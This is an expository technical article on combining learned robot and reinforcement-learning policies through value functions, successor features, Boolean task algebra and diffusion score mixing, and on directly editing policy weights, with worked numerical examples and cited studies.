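# Combining and directly editing learned robot and agent policies

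## What it means to combine a policy and to edit one

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes, or to probabilities over actions. A learned policy is produced by training, so no programmer wrote it and often no programmer can read it. People would like to combine and edit learned policies as they routinely do with ordinary software. Combining means making two policies into a new one that behaves as intended, without retraining from scratch. Editing means directly changing one piece of a single policy's behaviour while keeping the rest as it was.

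### A policy for one small task

Suppose a robot arm is holding a cube and has to put it in a bowl. The gripper can be at any of a dozen positions in a row above a table, and the bowl is under one of them. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the gripper's position and whether it still holds the cube. The actions are left, right and release. The reward is a number the designer assigns to each outcome, such as 1 for releasing the cube over the bowl and 0 for everything else. Any release ends the episode. "Move toward the bowl, and release once above it" is a policy for this task.

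The Q-function of a policy gives the total future reward expected after taking an action in a state and then following that policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

Here π is the policy, R(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (For tasks of a fixed length the discount is unnecessary, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simply adds up the rewards to the last step.)

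If the gripper is two positions to the left of the bowl and γ is 0.9, moving right has a Q-value of 0.81, because the reward of 1 arrives two steps later. Moving left has a value of about 0.66, since the arm then has to come back. Releasing on the spot has a value of 0. An agent with these Q-values needs no separate policy, because it can take the action with the largest value. Unlike the policy alone, the Q-values also show how good the second-best action is, which matters when two tasks require the arm to move in different directions.

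### What a learned policy is made of

The simplest form of a policy is a table with one row per state. This works for a dozen gripper positions, but the table quickly becomes too large. If the gripper, the cube and the bowl can each be in any of 1,000 places, it needs a billion rows. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* suggests that something smaller may be possible because similar states generally have similar values and similar best actions.

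A decision tree picks an action through a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the gripper left of the bowl?" A program can express the same questions as if-statements. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that a language model can write such a program, which people can then read and adjust.

Most current robot policies are neural networks, which compute their output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. With that function, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives 0.5 and 0.2 produces 0.8. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the camera shows. The 0.8 is an activation, which changes with the input. Atkinson (2024) observes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*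 that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify its behaviour. However, the weights are very hard to interpret.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that relates images to text. The VLA takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) requires a VLA to generate the control commands itself, which excludes systems that only pick from a list of ready-made skills. Some VLAs have a separate part, the action expert, that turns the vision-language model's internal state into movements.

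π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is the VLA that appears most often in recent work on editing. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) studied a version with about 3.35 billion weights. This version receives two small camera images and the positions of the joints and gripper, and it plans 15 steps at a time, each with seven joint commands and one gripper command.

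### Combining policies

Composition means building a new policy from existing ones by a fixed operation, with little or no further training. A composition needs both an operation on policies and a statement of what the result should do, because the operation alone doesn't determine whether the result is good. For example, averaging the outputs of two policies always gives a result, but if one policy steers a robot arm to the left of a vase and the other steers it to the right, the average steers the arm into the vase. Whether that is a failure depends on what the combined policy was for.

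One common aim is to do two tasks at once, such as reaching the bowl while staying clear of the vase. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a pick-and-place task built from separate policies for reaching the right x-coordinate, reaching the right y-coordinate and avoiding obstacles. They express "do X and Y" by averaging the rewards of the separate tasks. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, take the minimum instead. Suppose one task gives a reward of 1 for ending in the left half of the table and another gives 1 for ending in the near half. The far left corner satisfies only the first, so the minimum there is 0 but the average is 0.5. With averaging, if every step carries a penalty, an arm that starts in that corner may do best by staying put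 and never finishing the job.

A robot that may do either of two tasks, whichever is easier from its current position, needs a reward equal to the maximum of the two tasks' rewards, or a smoothed version of that maximum. Haarnoja's group considers this combination less useful for robots. An arm, for example, can satisfy "move to the target or avoid the obstacle" by sitting still.

Doing one task after the other is a different problem. Only one policy runs at a time, and the difficulty is deciding when to switch and making sure the first policy leaves the robot in a state from which the second can start. The meaning of "or" varies between papers. *Composing Task-Agnostic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) uses it for combining skills in sequence, while Haarnoja's group uses it for a choice between goals. Qureshi's group also trains a network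 to weigh the existing skills for each new task, so their method is at best a borderline case of composition as defined above.

The remaining aim is to pool two policies for the same task, perhaps because they use different sensors. The sensible test is whether the pooled policy beats the better of the two, since otherwise one could run that one alone. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Compose Your Policies!* that it can, and they attribute this to the two policies' errors partly cancelling. The gain depends on how much weight each policy gets, and the best weighting differs from task to task.

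### Editing a policy directly

A direct edit changes a policy's rules, code, activations or weights without retraining, to produce a stated change in behaviour. It may change one comparison in a program, alter a network's activations while the policy runs, or permanently overwrite some of the network's weights.

Fine-tuning and direct editing both change a policy's weights, but they differ mainly in how those weights are chosen. The usual remedy for a robot that fails at one step is to collect demonstrations of that step and fine-tune, which means continuing the training on the new data. An optimisation procedure then works out which weights to change. An editor instead has to decide which part of the policy to change, and needs some account of why that part is responsible for the failure. Fine-tuning can also change every weight, whereas *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot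 Foundation Models* (Coelho and Solowjow, 2026) reports successful edits that changed about 6,000 out of 3.35 billion.

Rewording an instruction changes the policy's input without changing the policy. In Abbas and Seraj's study, a policy told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl" usually let go of the cube before reaching the bowl. With the same weights, it succeeded in 22 of 32 episodes when given a more explicit wording, compared with 3 of 32 for the original. That may be enough for a user who can choose the wording, but the policy still usually fails when given the original instruction.

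Another option is to freeze the policy and train a separate module to correct its actions. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "action editing" in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*. Their modules, trained on 112 tasks, raised average success on 18 other tasks from 23.3% to between 50.0% and 57.6%, depending on the training recipe. However, the policy still has its original fault, and there is now a second trained network to understand.

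Four tests apply to a direct edit: whether it produces the intended change, whether someone predicted that change beforehand, whether the policy's other behaviour survives, and whether the change holds in situations beyond those used to design the edit. The prediction test is an addition; the other three come from work on correcting facts in language models. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) tests whether the edited model gives the new answer to the target input and to equivalent inputs, and whether its outputs on unrelated inputs barely change. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives much the same criteria.

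An edit can aim to change something narrower than success at the task. One of Coelho and Solowjow's edits lowered the arm's approach to a can, as intended, but success rose only from 38% to 41% on 200 new scenes, a difference that chance could explain. Simulated episodes do not repeat exactly, so chance affects results more than one might expect. When Abbas and Seraj reran unchanged weights from the same starting conditions, about a third of the outcomes flipped, so a handful of repaired episodes is very weak evidence that an edit worked.

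Editing a policy differs from trial and error because the editor predicts what a change will do. Someone who tries a thousand random changes and keeps the best one may end up with a better policy and no idea why it is better. Abbas and Seraj rule this out by forbidding blind search and requiring a written hypothesis before each evaluation. Reversing an edit is a stricter test of the explanation behind it. Coelho and Solowjow's edit lowered the gripper onto a bell when it would otherwise hover. When they flipped the sign of the edit, hovering failures rose from 4 to 19 in 100 scenes, as their explanation implies. A lucky disturbance of the network would not produce this reversal.

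An edit's locality is the degree to which it leaves other behaviour unchanged. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, tested an edit to the numbers that π0.5 uses to represent certain words. No outcome changed on 430 test instructions that contained none of those words, but this was close to guaranteed because the policy never reads an altered number on those inputs. The 335 instructions that did contain an altered word are more informative. On these, 48 failures became successes and 4 successes became failures. Damage is most likely on inputs closely related to the edit, so locality tests should concentrate on them.

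For the final test, researchers use held-out seeds, which are random starting conditions they set aside while designing the edit. Coelho and Solowjow also fixed the pass mark in advance. Results from Zhang and colleagues show why such precautions are worthwhile. In 13 further sessions on other robot failures, their language model editor kept only one edit after its own practice runs, and that edit showed no significant gain on held-out cases.

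### Why people want each property

The main reason to compose policies is that it requires fewer training runs. Ten objectives can form 1,023 different sets that a user might want satisfied together. Training a separate policy for each set takes 1,023 runs, but if policies compose, ten are enough. Haarnoja and colleagues make this argument for physical robots in particular, where each run takes hours on a real machine.

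Editing could help when a policy is competent but does the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in new surroundings but pursue an unintended goal. For instance, an agent may avoid every obstacle but go to the wrong place. More training in the original surroundings may never expose the fault, because the intended and unintended goals can earn the same reward there. If someone could find the part of the policy that determines the goal, they could correct it and keep the skills. They could correct an unsafe habit, such as closing a gripper too early, in the same way.

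An edit also tests an explanation of what the edited weights do. Giving a plausible explanation of a group of weights is much easier than using it to predict what will happen when those weights change. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model directly read and write the weights of other networks. They think the approach may matter for interpretability as well as for improving performance.

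Learned policies can be hard to combine and hard to edit for the same reason. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Kintsugi* that knowledge stored in places such as neural weights is difficult to inspect, validate, recombine and reuse. Despite this shared obstacle, the definitions don't require a policy that is good for one purpose to be good for the other. Skills that combine cleanly may still be hard to correct, and a policy that people can correct may not supply parts they can combine. Whether one property brings the other in practice therefore has to be examined.

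## Combining policies through their value functions

Q-functions assign values even to actions a policy would not choose, so several methods combine policies by doing arithmetic on these values and acting on the result, without examining the networks' internals. Proofs show that the combined policy is optimal for some classes of task, but tests on physical robots are much rarer.

### Problems whose solutions add exactly

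Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, described a class of control problems whose optimal solutions combine without any error. In these problems the system drifts when left alone, moving from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′|x). The controller can replace p with another distribution u, provided u allows no move that the drift rules out. It pays for this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between u and p, a measure of how far u departs from p. Each state also has a running cost q(x), and the place where the system finally stops has a final cost f(x). If v(x) is the lowest expected total cost from x, then

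$$v(x) = q(x) + \min_{u}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim u}\,v(x')\Big]$$

The minimum works out to −log E[exp(−v(x′))], with x′ drawn from the drift p. Substituting z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability of a state, gives

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\,[z(x')]$$

This equation is linear in z, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. If several tasks differ only in their final costs f₁, f₂, …, and a new task has a final cost f that satisfies exp(−f) = Σ wₖ exp(−fₖ), then z = Σ wₖzₖ at the end states and, by linearity, everywhere else. The optimal controller for the new task mixes the old ones, with controller k weighted by wₖzₖ(x) / Σ wⱼzⱼ(x) at state x.

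Suppose the two tasks are reaching bowl A and reaching bowl B, with equal weights. If the desirability of the current position is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, the combined controller draws its next move from A's controller with probability 0.75. The combined final cost is a smoothed minimum of the two costs, so reaching either bowl completes the combined task. Todorov tested this method on a simulated two-joint arm with about 20 million discrete states. The arm went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and it could change targets if something knocked it off course.

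The combination is exact only under strong assumptions. The tasks must share their dynamics, running cost and end states, so "avoid the vase on the way" can't be one of the components unless every component includes it. The control cost must also be the KL divergence (in continuous time, this becomes a quadratic cost tied to the amount of noise). *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) identifies the key restriction as noise and controls acting in the same subspace, which means that noise can push the system only in directions in which the motors can push it too. A cube that slips sideways in a gripper breaks this condition because no motor acts in that direction.

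### Adding Q-functions to do both tasks

For an "and", Haarnoja and colleagues carry their averaging of rewards over to the Q-functions, and approximate the Q-function of the combined task by the average of the two:

$$Q_{\Sigma}(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q_1^*(s,a) + Q_2^*(s,a)\big)$$

They use maximum-entropy policies, which training rewards for being random as well as for succeeding. Such a policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α sets how much randomness is worth. Averaging the Q-functions therefore multiplies the two policies' probabilities, up to a square root and rescaling, and an action stays likely only if both policies find it acceptable. (Some ways of combining diffusion policies rest on a similar multiplication.)

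The randomness matters because each policy retains many ways of doing its own task, including some that also suit the other task. In one simulated test, an arm learned to push a cylinder to a given x-coordinate, and separately to a given y-coordinate. The reward for the x task doesn't depend on y, so a maximum-entropy policy for x leaves the cylinder at a wide range of y-coordinates, and merging it with the y policy narrows that range to the target. On average, the merged policies left the cylinder 0.09 to 0.15 units from three combined targets, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained on those targets directly. Merging required fitting a small network to draw actions from the summed Q-function, but this reused old data and took very little time.

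Haarnoja's group also bounded the error. If Q*₍C₎ is the true optimal Q-function for the averaged reward, then

$$Q_{\Sigma}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_C^*(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\Sigma}(s,a) - C^*(s,a)$$

$$C^*(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{1/2}\big(\pi_1^*(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2^*(\cdot|s')\big) + \max_{a'} C^*(s',a')\Big]$$

The average is never too low, but it can be too high by as much as C*. D₁⸝₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 1/2, which measures how much the two policies disagree in a state. It is zero if they give the same probabilities. With two actions, it is about 1.0 if one policy goes left 90% of the time and the other goes right 90% of the time. At 99% it is about 3.2, and it is infinite for two deterministic policies that choose different actions. C* adds up this disagreement along whichever future path makes it largest.

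A second bound shows that the combined policy's actual return falls short of the optimum by at most the discounted sum of C* along the path it takes. Haarnoja and colleagues think this bound is probably quite loose, so it is more useful as a guide to when adding value functions should work than as a numerical estimate. Adding should work where the policies agree, or where the actions one policy favors do little to reduce the other's expected return.

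The method was also tested on a physical Sawyer arm. In about two hours of training, the arm learned to press one Lego block onto another, and it succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials. A second policy learned to avoid a fixed obstacle. The stacking policy, the avoidance policy and their combination then each got ten trials with the obstacle in place. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in three trials. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten trials.

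The ten-out-of-ten result came from a favourable case, because the avoidance policy's reward also included moving towards the target block, so the two policies matched along most of the route. A person also had to split the task into these subtasks, which Qureshi and colleagues count as a weakness of both Todorov's and Haarnoja's approaches.

### A fork where the sum misleads

Adding can fail badly even when both Q-functions are perfectly accurate. Consider a robot with three available actions and two tasks:

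| Action | Value for task 1 | Value for task 2 | Sum | Most the robot can really earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The middle has the highest sum, a predicted total of 12. But suppose the middle leads to a fork, where one branch finishes task 1 and the other finishes task 2. Each branch earns a reward of 6, and the robot can't come back to try the other. It ends up with 6, when going left or right would have earned 10. Averaging the values gives 5, 6 and 5, so the robot would still choose the middle.

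This happens because a Q-function predicts the reward from taking an action *and then following a particular policy*. The first 6 is correct if the robot follows policy 1 after the middle action, and the second 6 is correct if it follows policy 2. The two policies take different branches at the fork, so no single policy can collect both rewards.

The Q-values for this state are not enough to detect the problem. If the middle led to a place where the robot could finish both tasks, the first two columns could be exactly the same, and 12 would be the right answer. A rule that uses only these six numbers will get one of the two situations wrong. To get both right, it also needs information about what the policies do later.

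Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, supply that information by learning it. They call plain addition "compositional optimism" and prove that, for maximum-entropy policies, subtracting the right correction makes it exact:

$$Q_b^*(s,a) = b\,Q_1^*(s,a) + (1-b)\,Q_2^*(s,a) - C_b(s,a)$$

Here b is the weight on task 1, and C_b accumulates the future disagreement between the two policies. In the fork example, where the values are added instead of averaged, the correction would need to be 6 for the middle and 0 for the other actions. A network can learn C_b from the experience already collected while training the two policies. But each pair of policies requires training another network, and the correction becomes much harder to estimate with more than two tasks.

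When skills run one after the other, their Q-functions can be learned without any assumptions about the future. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes skills that are trained independently, each with a Q-function that estimates only whether one execution of that skill will succeed. The hand-over from one skill to the next then needs a separate check.

### Choosing the best known policy at every step

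Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the new task's reward instead of the old tasks' values. For every known policy πᵢ, they calculate how much of the *new* reward the agent would earn by taking action a and following πᵢ from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

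Generalized policy improvement uses the new reward to evaluate each action under each old policy, then picks the action with the highest value under any one policy. At the fork, where the new reward is the sum of the two old ones, going left earns 10 under policy 1, going right earns 10 under policy 2, and taking the middle path earns 6 under either. The agent goes left or right and earns the 10 it expected. Each value comes from following a single policy, so the rule can't add up rewards from two futures that can't both happen.

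The new policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as every policy it draws on. To see why, let Q_max(s,a) be the largest of the known policies' values. For every policy i,

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_{\max}(s',a')\Big] \;\ge\; R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\Big] = Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The left side is the value of taking action a, using the new rule for one step, and then following whichever known policy looked best. The right side is the value of following policy i throughout. Using the new rule for one step therefore never lowers the value. The same argument applies to each further step, so using it indefinitely never lowers the value either. The new policy can do better than all the old ones if different policies are best in different states.

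Real Q-functions contain errors, which weaken the guarantee. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the new policy can fall short of the best old one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall could be as large as 20. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100 after discounting.

The rule needs the value of every old policy under the new reward, which would normally mean evaluating each one again. Successor features remove most of that work. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of what just happened, r = φ · w, where φ describes the event and w expresses how much each feature matters. The weights don't change over time, so they come out of the sum:

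$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\phi_t\cdot w\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\phi_t\Big]\cdot w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

The vector ψ contains the successor features, which are the discounted amounts of each feature the agent can expect in the future. For example, one feature might record the cube landing in the bowl and another the arm hitting the vase. Suppose a fast policy has successor features (0.9, 0.5) and a careful one has (0.7, 0). If the penalty for hitting the vase equals the reward for success, w is (1, −1), and the careful policy scores higher, 0.7 to 0.4. If the penalty is only a fifth of the reward, w is (1, −0.2), and the fast policy scores higher, 0.8 to 0.7. Changing the priorities only requires multiplying ψ by a new w, with no retraining. If w is not given, the agent can estimate it from observed rewards and then apply generalized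 policy improvement. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this procedure for new tasks in general.

Barreto and colleagues tested the combination on a simulated two-joint arm with 12 target positions, training on only four of them. While the agent was learning to reach one target, its performance also improved on the others, including the eight it never trained on.

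The reward has to be a weighted sum of the available features, though, so if no feature records noise, no choice of the weights w can reward the robot for being quiet. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) gives a near-optimality result for rewards of this form, in a version of the method that keeps the policy close to a reference policy. Performance also depends on the policies being combined, since doing at least as well as several bad policies can still mean doing badly. Barreto's group proved that the possible loss relative to the optimum grows with the distance between the new w and the nearest w for which the agent already has an optimal policy.

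Hunt and colleagues compared generalized policy improvement with adding Q-functions in a small grid world. When one task rewarded going left and the other going right, generalized policy improvement did well, but adding the Q-functions produced a policy that never settled on a direction. Adding them worked well when the tasks were compatible, such as going left and going up, whereas generalized policy improvement often failed to pursue both.

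Neither generalized policy improvement nor the sum did well on a task called "tricky". In one corner of the grid, one square gave a reward of 1 for the first task and another gave 1 for the second. The opposite corner gave 0.75 for each task. When the two rewards are averaged, the shared corner is worth 0.75 and each of the separate squares only 0.5. Generalized policy improvement undervalues the shared corner because no known policy goes there. The sum makes the same mistake as at the fork by treating both separate rewards as available together. With the learned correction, the agent reached the shared reward, both in the grid and in a similar test with a simulated five-jointed arm.

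One could instead collect enough policies to include an optimal one for every possible w, but the number required often grows exponentially with the number of features, as Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*. They train an additional policy that changes w from one state to the next, which lets the existing policies produce behaviour that no fixed w would give. They prove that this can solve every task of the form φ · w optimally, with no more base policies than the full collection and often fewer. The additional policy needs its own training, but the method still takes less training than covering every task.

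*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also applies successor features to a physical humanoid, the 29-joint Unitree G1. It trains one network in simulation to represent a family of policies indexed by a vector z. To turn a new reward r into behaviour, it averages r(s)B(s) over stored states, where B(s) is a learned description of each state, and runs the policy for the resulting z. This avoids retraining for each reward.

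The average is linear, so adding two rewards adds their vectors. The network then supplies a policy for the summed reward, so there is no need to add the values of two policies that may later disagree. If the network is accurate for the summed vector, the fork causes no trouble. But this method requires one large training run that covers many tasks in advance, and it doesn't help someone who already has two separately trained policies.

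Making the humanoid policy fit for a real robot also reduced its performance. In simulation, an idealised version with full information about the robot's state and unvarying physics averaged 299 on the reward tasks, while the deployable version, tested with randomised physics, averaged 222. The system builds on *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), which reports that earlier methods of this kind worked poorly on unstable bodies with many joints. Both systems use recordings of human motion to keep training close to useful movements.

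### Logic on goals

The Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues offers "and", "or" and "not", and deals with the fork by making the destination part of the value function. An ordinary Q-function reflects only the most rewarding goal from the current state, usually the nearest one. An extended Q-function, written Q̄(s, g, a), gives a value for every goal g, with a large penalty for ending at any other goal. Once g is fixed, the best route to it is the same for every task. Two extended Q-functions therefore make the same assumption about what happens next, which two ordinary ones may not. The operations are

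$$\text{AND:}\ \min(\bar Q_1,\bar Q_2)\qquad \text{OR:}\ \max(\bar Q_1,\bar Q_2)\qquad \text{NOT:}\ (\bar Q_{\mathcal U}+\bar Q_{\varnothing})-\bar Q_1$$

where Q̄ with the subscript 𝒰 is for the task in which every goal is desirable, and Q̄ with the subscript ∅ is for the task in which none is. To act, the agent takes the action with the largest value for any goal.

For example, take four rooms with one goal in each. Every move costs 0.1, and stopping at a goal pays 2 if the task wants it and −0.1 if not. An agent in the top-right room has learned two tasks, "reach a top room" and "reach a left room". Its values for heading to each goal are as follows:

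| Goal | Moves away | Top | Left | Top AND left | Top OR left | NOT top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 3 | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Bottom right | 7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| Top left | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Bottom left | 14 | −1.5 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For "top and left" the largest value is 1.0, so the agent heads for the top-left room. For "top or left" it stops at the nearby top-right goal, and for "not top" it goes to the bottom right. At the earlier fork, each final destination is worth 0 for one of the tasks, so the minimum is 0 everywhere, which is correct because no destination there satisfies both.

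These results are exact if all tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics, if actions have no random effects, and if rewards differ only at the goals. The complete set of logical laws also requires each goal to be either wanted or unwanted, with no degrees in between. The Lego experiment does not meet the condition on rewards, because avoiding an obstacle along the way is not a property of the final state.

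Each base task labels every goal yes or no, so K base tasks can distinguish up to 2^K goals. A task is any subset of those goals, so the algebra can express up to 2^(2^K) tasks. That is 16 tasks with two base tasks, 256 with three, and 65,536 with four. For 40 goals, Nangue Tasse and colleagues' formula gives six base tasks, although they report seven for their experiment. An earlier method that supported only "or" would need 40. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained an agent on the screen images of a simple video game to collect blue objects and, separately, to collect squares. Without further training, the agent could collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

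These counts overstate the method's power. Each row of the table contains only two different values, one for when the goal is wanted in the task and one for when it isn't. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that this always happens under the algebra's assumptions when each goal is either wanted or unwanted. Two extended value functions, one for "every goal" and one for "no goal", are therefore enough however many goals there are. The agent can apply the logical operations to sets of goals and then look up the matching values. The hard part is learning to reach every goal. After that, a new task only changes which goals are wanted.

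This is less simple when actions have random effects. Suppose one throw lands the cube in bowl 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise on the floor, and a second does the same for bowl 2. A third throw always lands the cube in one of the bowls, with equal chances of either. If either bowl will do, the third throw is best because it always succeeds. But an agent that considers one bowl at a time gives the third throw only 0.5 for each bowl, so it picks one of the other throws, which fails a fifth of the time. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that, in the worst case, every non-empty set of desired goals can require a different best action, and 16 goals form 65,535 such sets.

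How much performance suffers in practice depends on how random the environment is. Nangue Tasse's group found policies identical or very close to optimal when they relaxed their assumptions, including the one about random effects. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof retrained value functions in a 16-goal grid world while raising the chance of a slip from 0 to 0.5. Both the original algebra and their simpler method performed near the optimum when slips were rare and worse as slips became common. The original algebra's performance fell faster, perhaps because each logical operation passes its errors on to the next. Their method lost this advantage in the video game, where a neural network estimates the values and the tasks involve shorter chains of logic.

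## Combining generative robot policies as they run

Combining policies through their values requires a Q-function for each one. Many current robot policies don't have one because they learn by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards. These policies are generative, meaning each represents a probability distribution over actions and samples from it by gradually turning random noise into an action. Two such policies can be combined by merging their outputs at each step of this process, before either has produced a finished action.

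### From noise to an action

A diffusion policy generates a short sequence of actions at a time. Training takes a demonstrated sequence, adds a known amount of random noise, and teaches a network to predict that noise from the corrupted sequence, the noise level and the robot's observation. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and repeats an update that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *PoCo*, write (in slightly different notation) as

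$$a^{t-1} = a^{t} - \gamma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(a^{t}, t \mid o) + \xi$$

Here aᵗ is the noisy sequence with t steps left, ε_θ is the network's noise prediction, o is the observation, γ_t is a step size, and ξ is a small amount of fresh noise. After the last step, the robot executes some or all of the sequence, observes the scene again and starts over.

The noise prediction also gives the score, the gradient of the log-probability of an action. If σ_t is the standard deviation of the noise at step t, the score is −ε_θ/σ_t. Subtracting the predicted noise therefore moves the sequence towards actions that are more probable under the policy.

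A flow policy works similarly, but its network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy sequence should move. In one set of tests with π0 and π0.5, five steps produced 50 actions, and the robot executed 25 of them before taking a new observation. At a given noise level, the velocity is usually a fixed multiple of the noisy sequence plus a fixed multiple of the score. Averaging two velocities with weights that add up to 1 therefore averages the scores too.

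### Mixing two policies at every step

To combine policies A and B, a program gives both networks the same noisy action sequence, mixes their two scores, updates the sequence with the result, and repeats. The networks can have different designs and use different sensors, but their actions must have the same format and scale. Both networks must also produce actions by denoising or flow, which rules out VLAs that output an action one token at a time.

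The scores are gradients of log-probabilities, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

$$\nabla_a \log p_A(a) + \nabla_a \log p_B(a) = \nabla_a \log\big[p_A(a)\,p_B(a)\big]$$

A weighted average corresponds to a product in which each policy has an exponent:

$$w\,\nabla_a \log p_A(a) + (1-w)\,\nabla_a \log p_B(a) = \nabla_a \log \frac{p_A(a)^{w}\,p_B(a)^{1-w}}{Z}$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It doesn't depend on a, so it vanishes from the gradient and nobody has to calculate it. (Averaging the Q-functions of maximum-entropy policies multiplies their probabilities in the same way.)

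Suppose a robot reaches an obstacle it can pass on either side. Policy A goes left with probability 0.9 and policy B with probability 0.2. Multiplying the policies' probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for left and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for right. Dividing by the total of 0.26 makes the probability of going left about 0.69. Averaging the scores with equal weights amounts to taking the square root of each product before normalizing, which lowers this probability to 0.60.

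Averaging finished actions gives a very different result. If each policy draws one action and the robot takes the average, it hits the obstacle whenever the two draws disagree, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The draws agree in the other 26% of cases, and in 69% of those both are left. Drawing from both policies repeatedly until they agree therefore gives the same distribution as the product.

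The denoising steps lead the two policies to agree, as in an example where −1 means passing on the left, 1 means passing on the right and 0 is the obstacle. If the noisy value is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the value is no evidence for either side. Each policy's best estimate of the clean action is therefore the average of its actions, which is −0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. At this noise level the score is the estimate minus the current value, so the scores add up to −0.2 and the next step goes slightly left. If the value later reaches −1 and the noise has fallen to 0.5, left has a probability above 99% under both policies, because a noisy value of −1 would be very unlikely if the clean action were 1. In other runs, the random starting noise leads both policies to the right.

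Patil, Sah and Gopalan (2024), in *Composing Diffusion Policies for Few-shot Learning of Movement Trajectories*, observed this kind of agreement with a simulated robot arm. One policy moved the arm along either +X or +Y, and the other moved it along either +X or −Y. An equal mixture of their scores moved the arm along +X, the only direction the policies shared.

Mixing scores doesn't help if the policies have no likely actions in common. If A always goes left and B always goes right, with equal, small variations around their usual paths, the product of their distributions peaks halfway between those paths, at the obstacle. Patil's group trained two diffusion models on separate clusters of points centred at (5, 5) and (−5, −5), and mixing their scores produced points in between. A composed policy is therefore safe at the obstacle only if there is a side that both policies are reasonably likely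 to choose.

### Why the product is only approximate

The equations above hold at any single noise level, but sampling across many levels introduces an error. At each level, the mixed score is the score of the product of the two *noised* distributions. To sample from the intended product, the sampler would need the score of the *noised product*, which is generally a different distribution.

For example, suppose both policies choose a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of their distributions has variance 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 raises this to 1.5. If the noise is added before multiplying, each distribution has variance 2 and their product has variance 1. The sampler should use the distribution with variance 1.5 but uses the one with variance 1, so the robot at the obstacle may not go left exactly 69% of the time.

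Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Policy*, derive the source of the error for a weighted average. It comes from a term proportional to

$$w(1-w)\,\lVert s_A(a) - s_B(a)\rVert^2$$

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. If this disagreement is the same for every action, normalisation cancels it and the result is exact. Errors arise when the scores disagree more about some actions than others.

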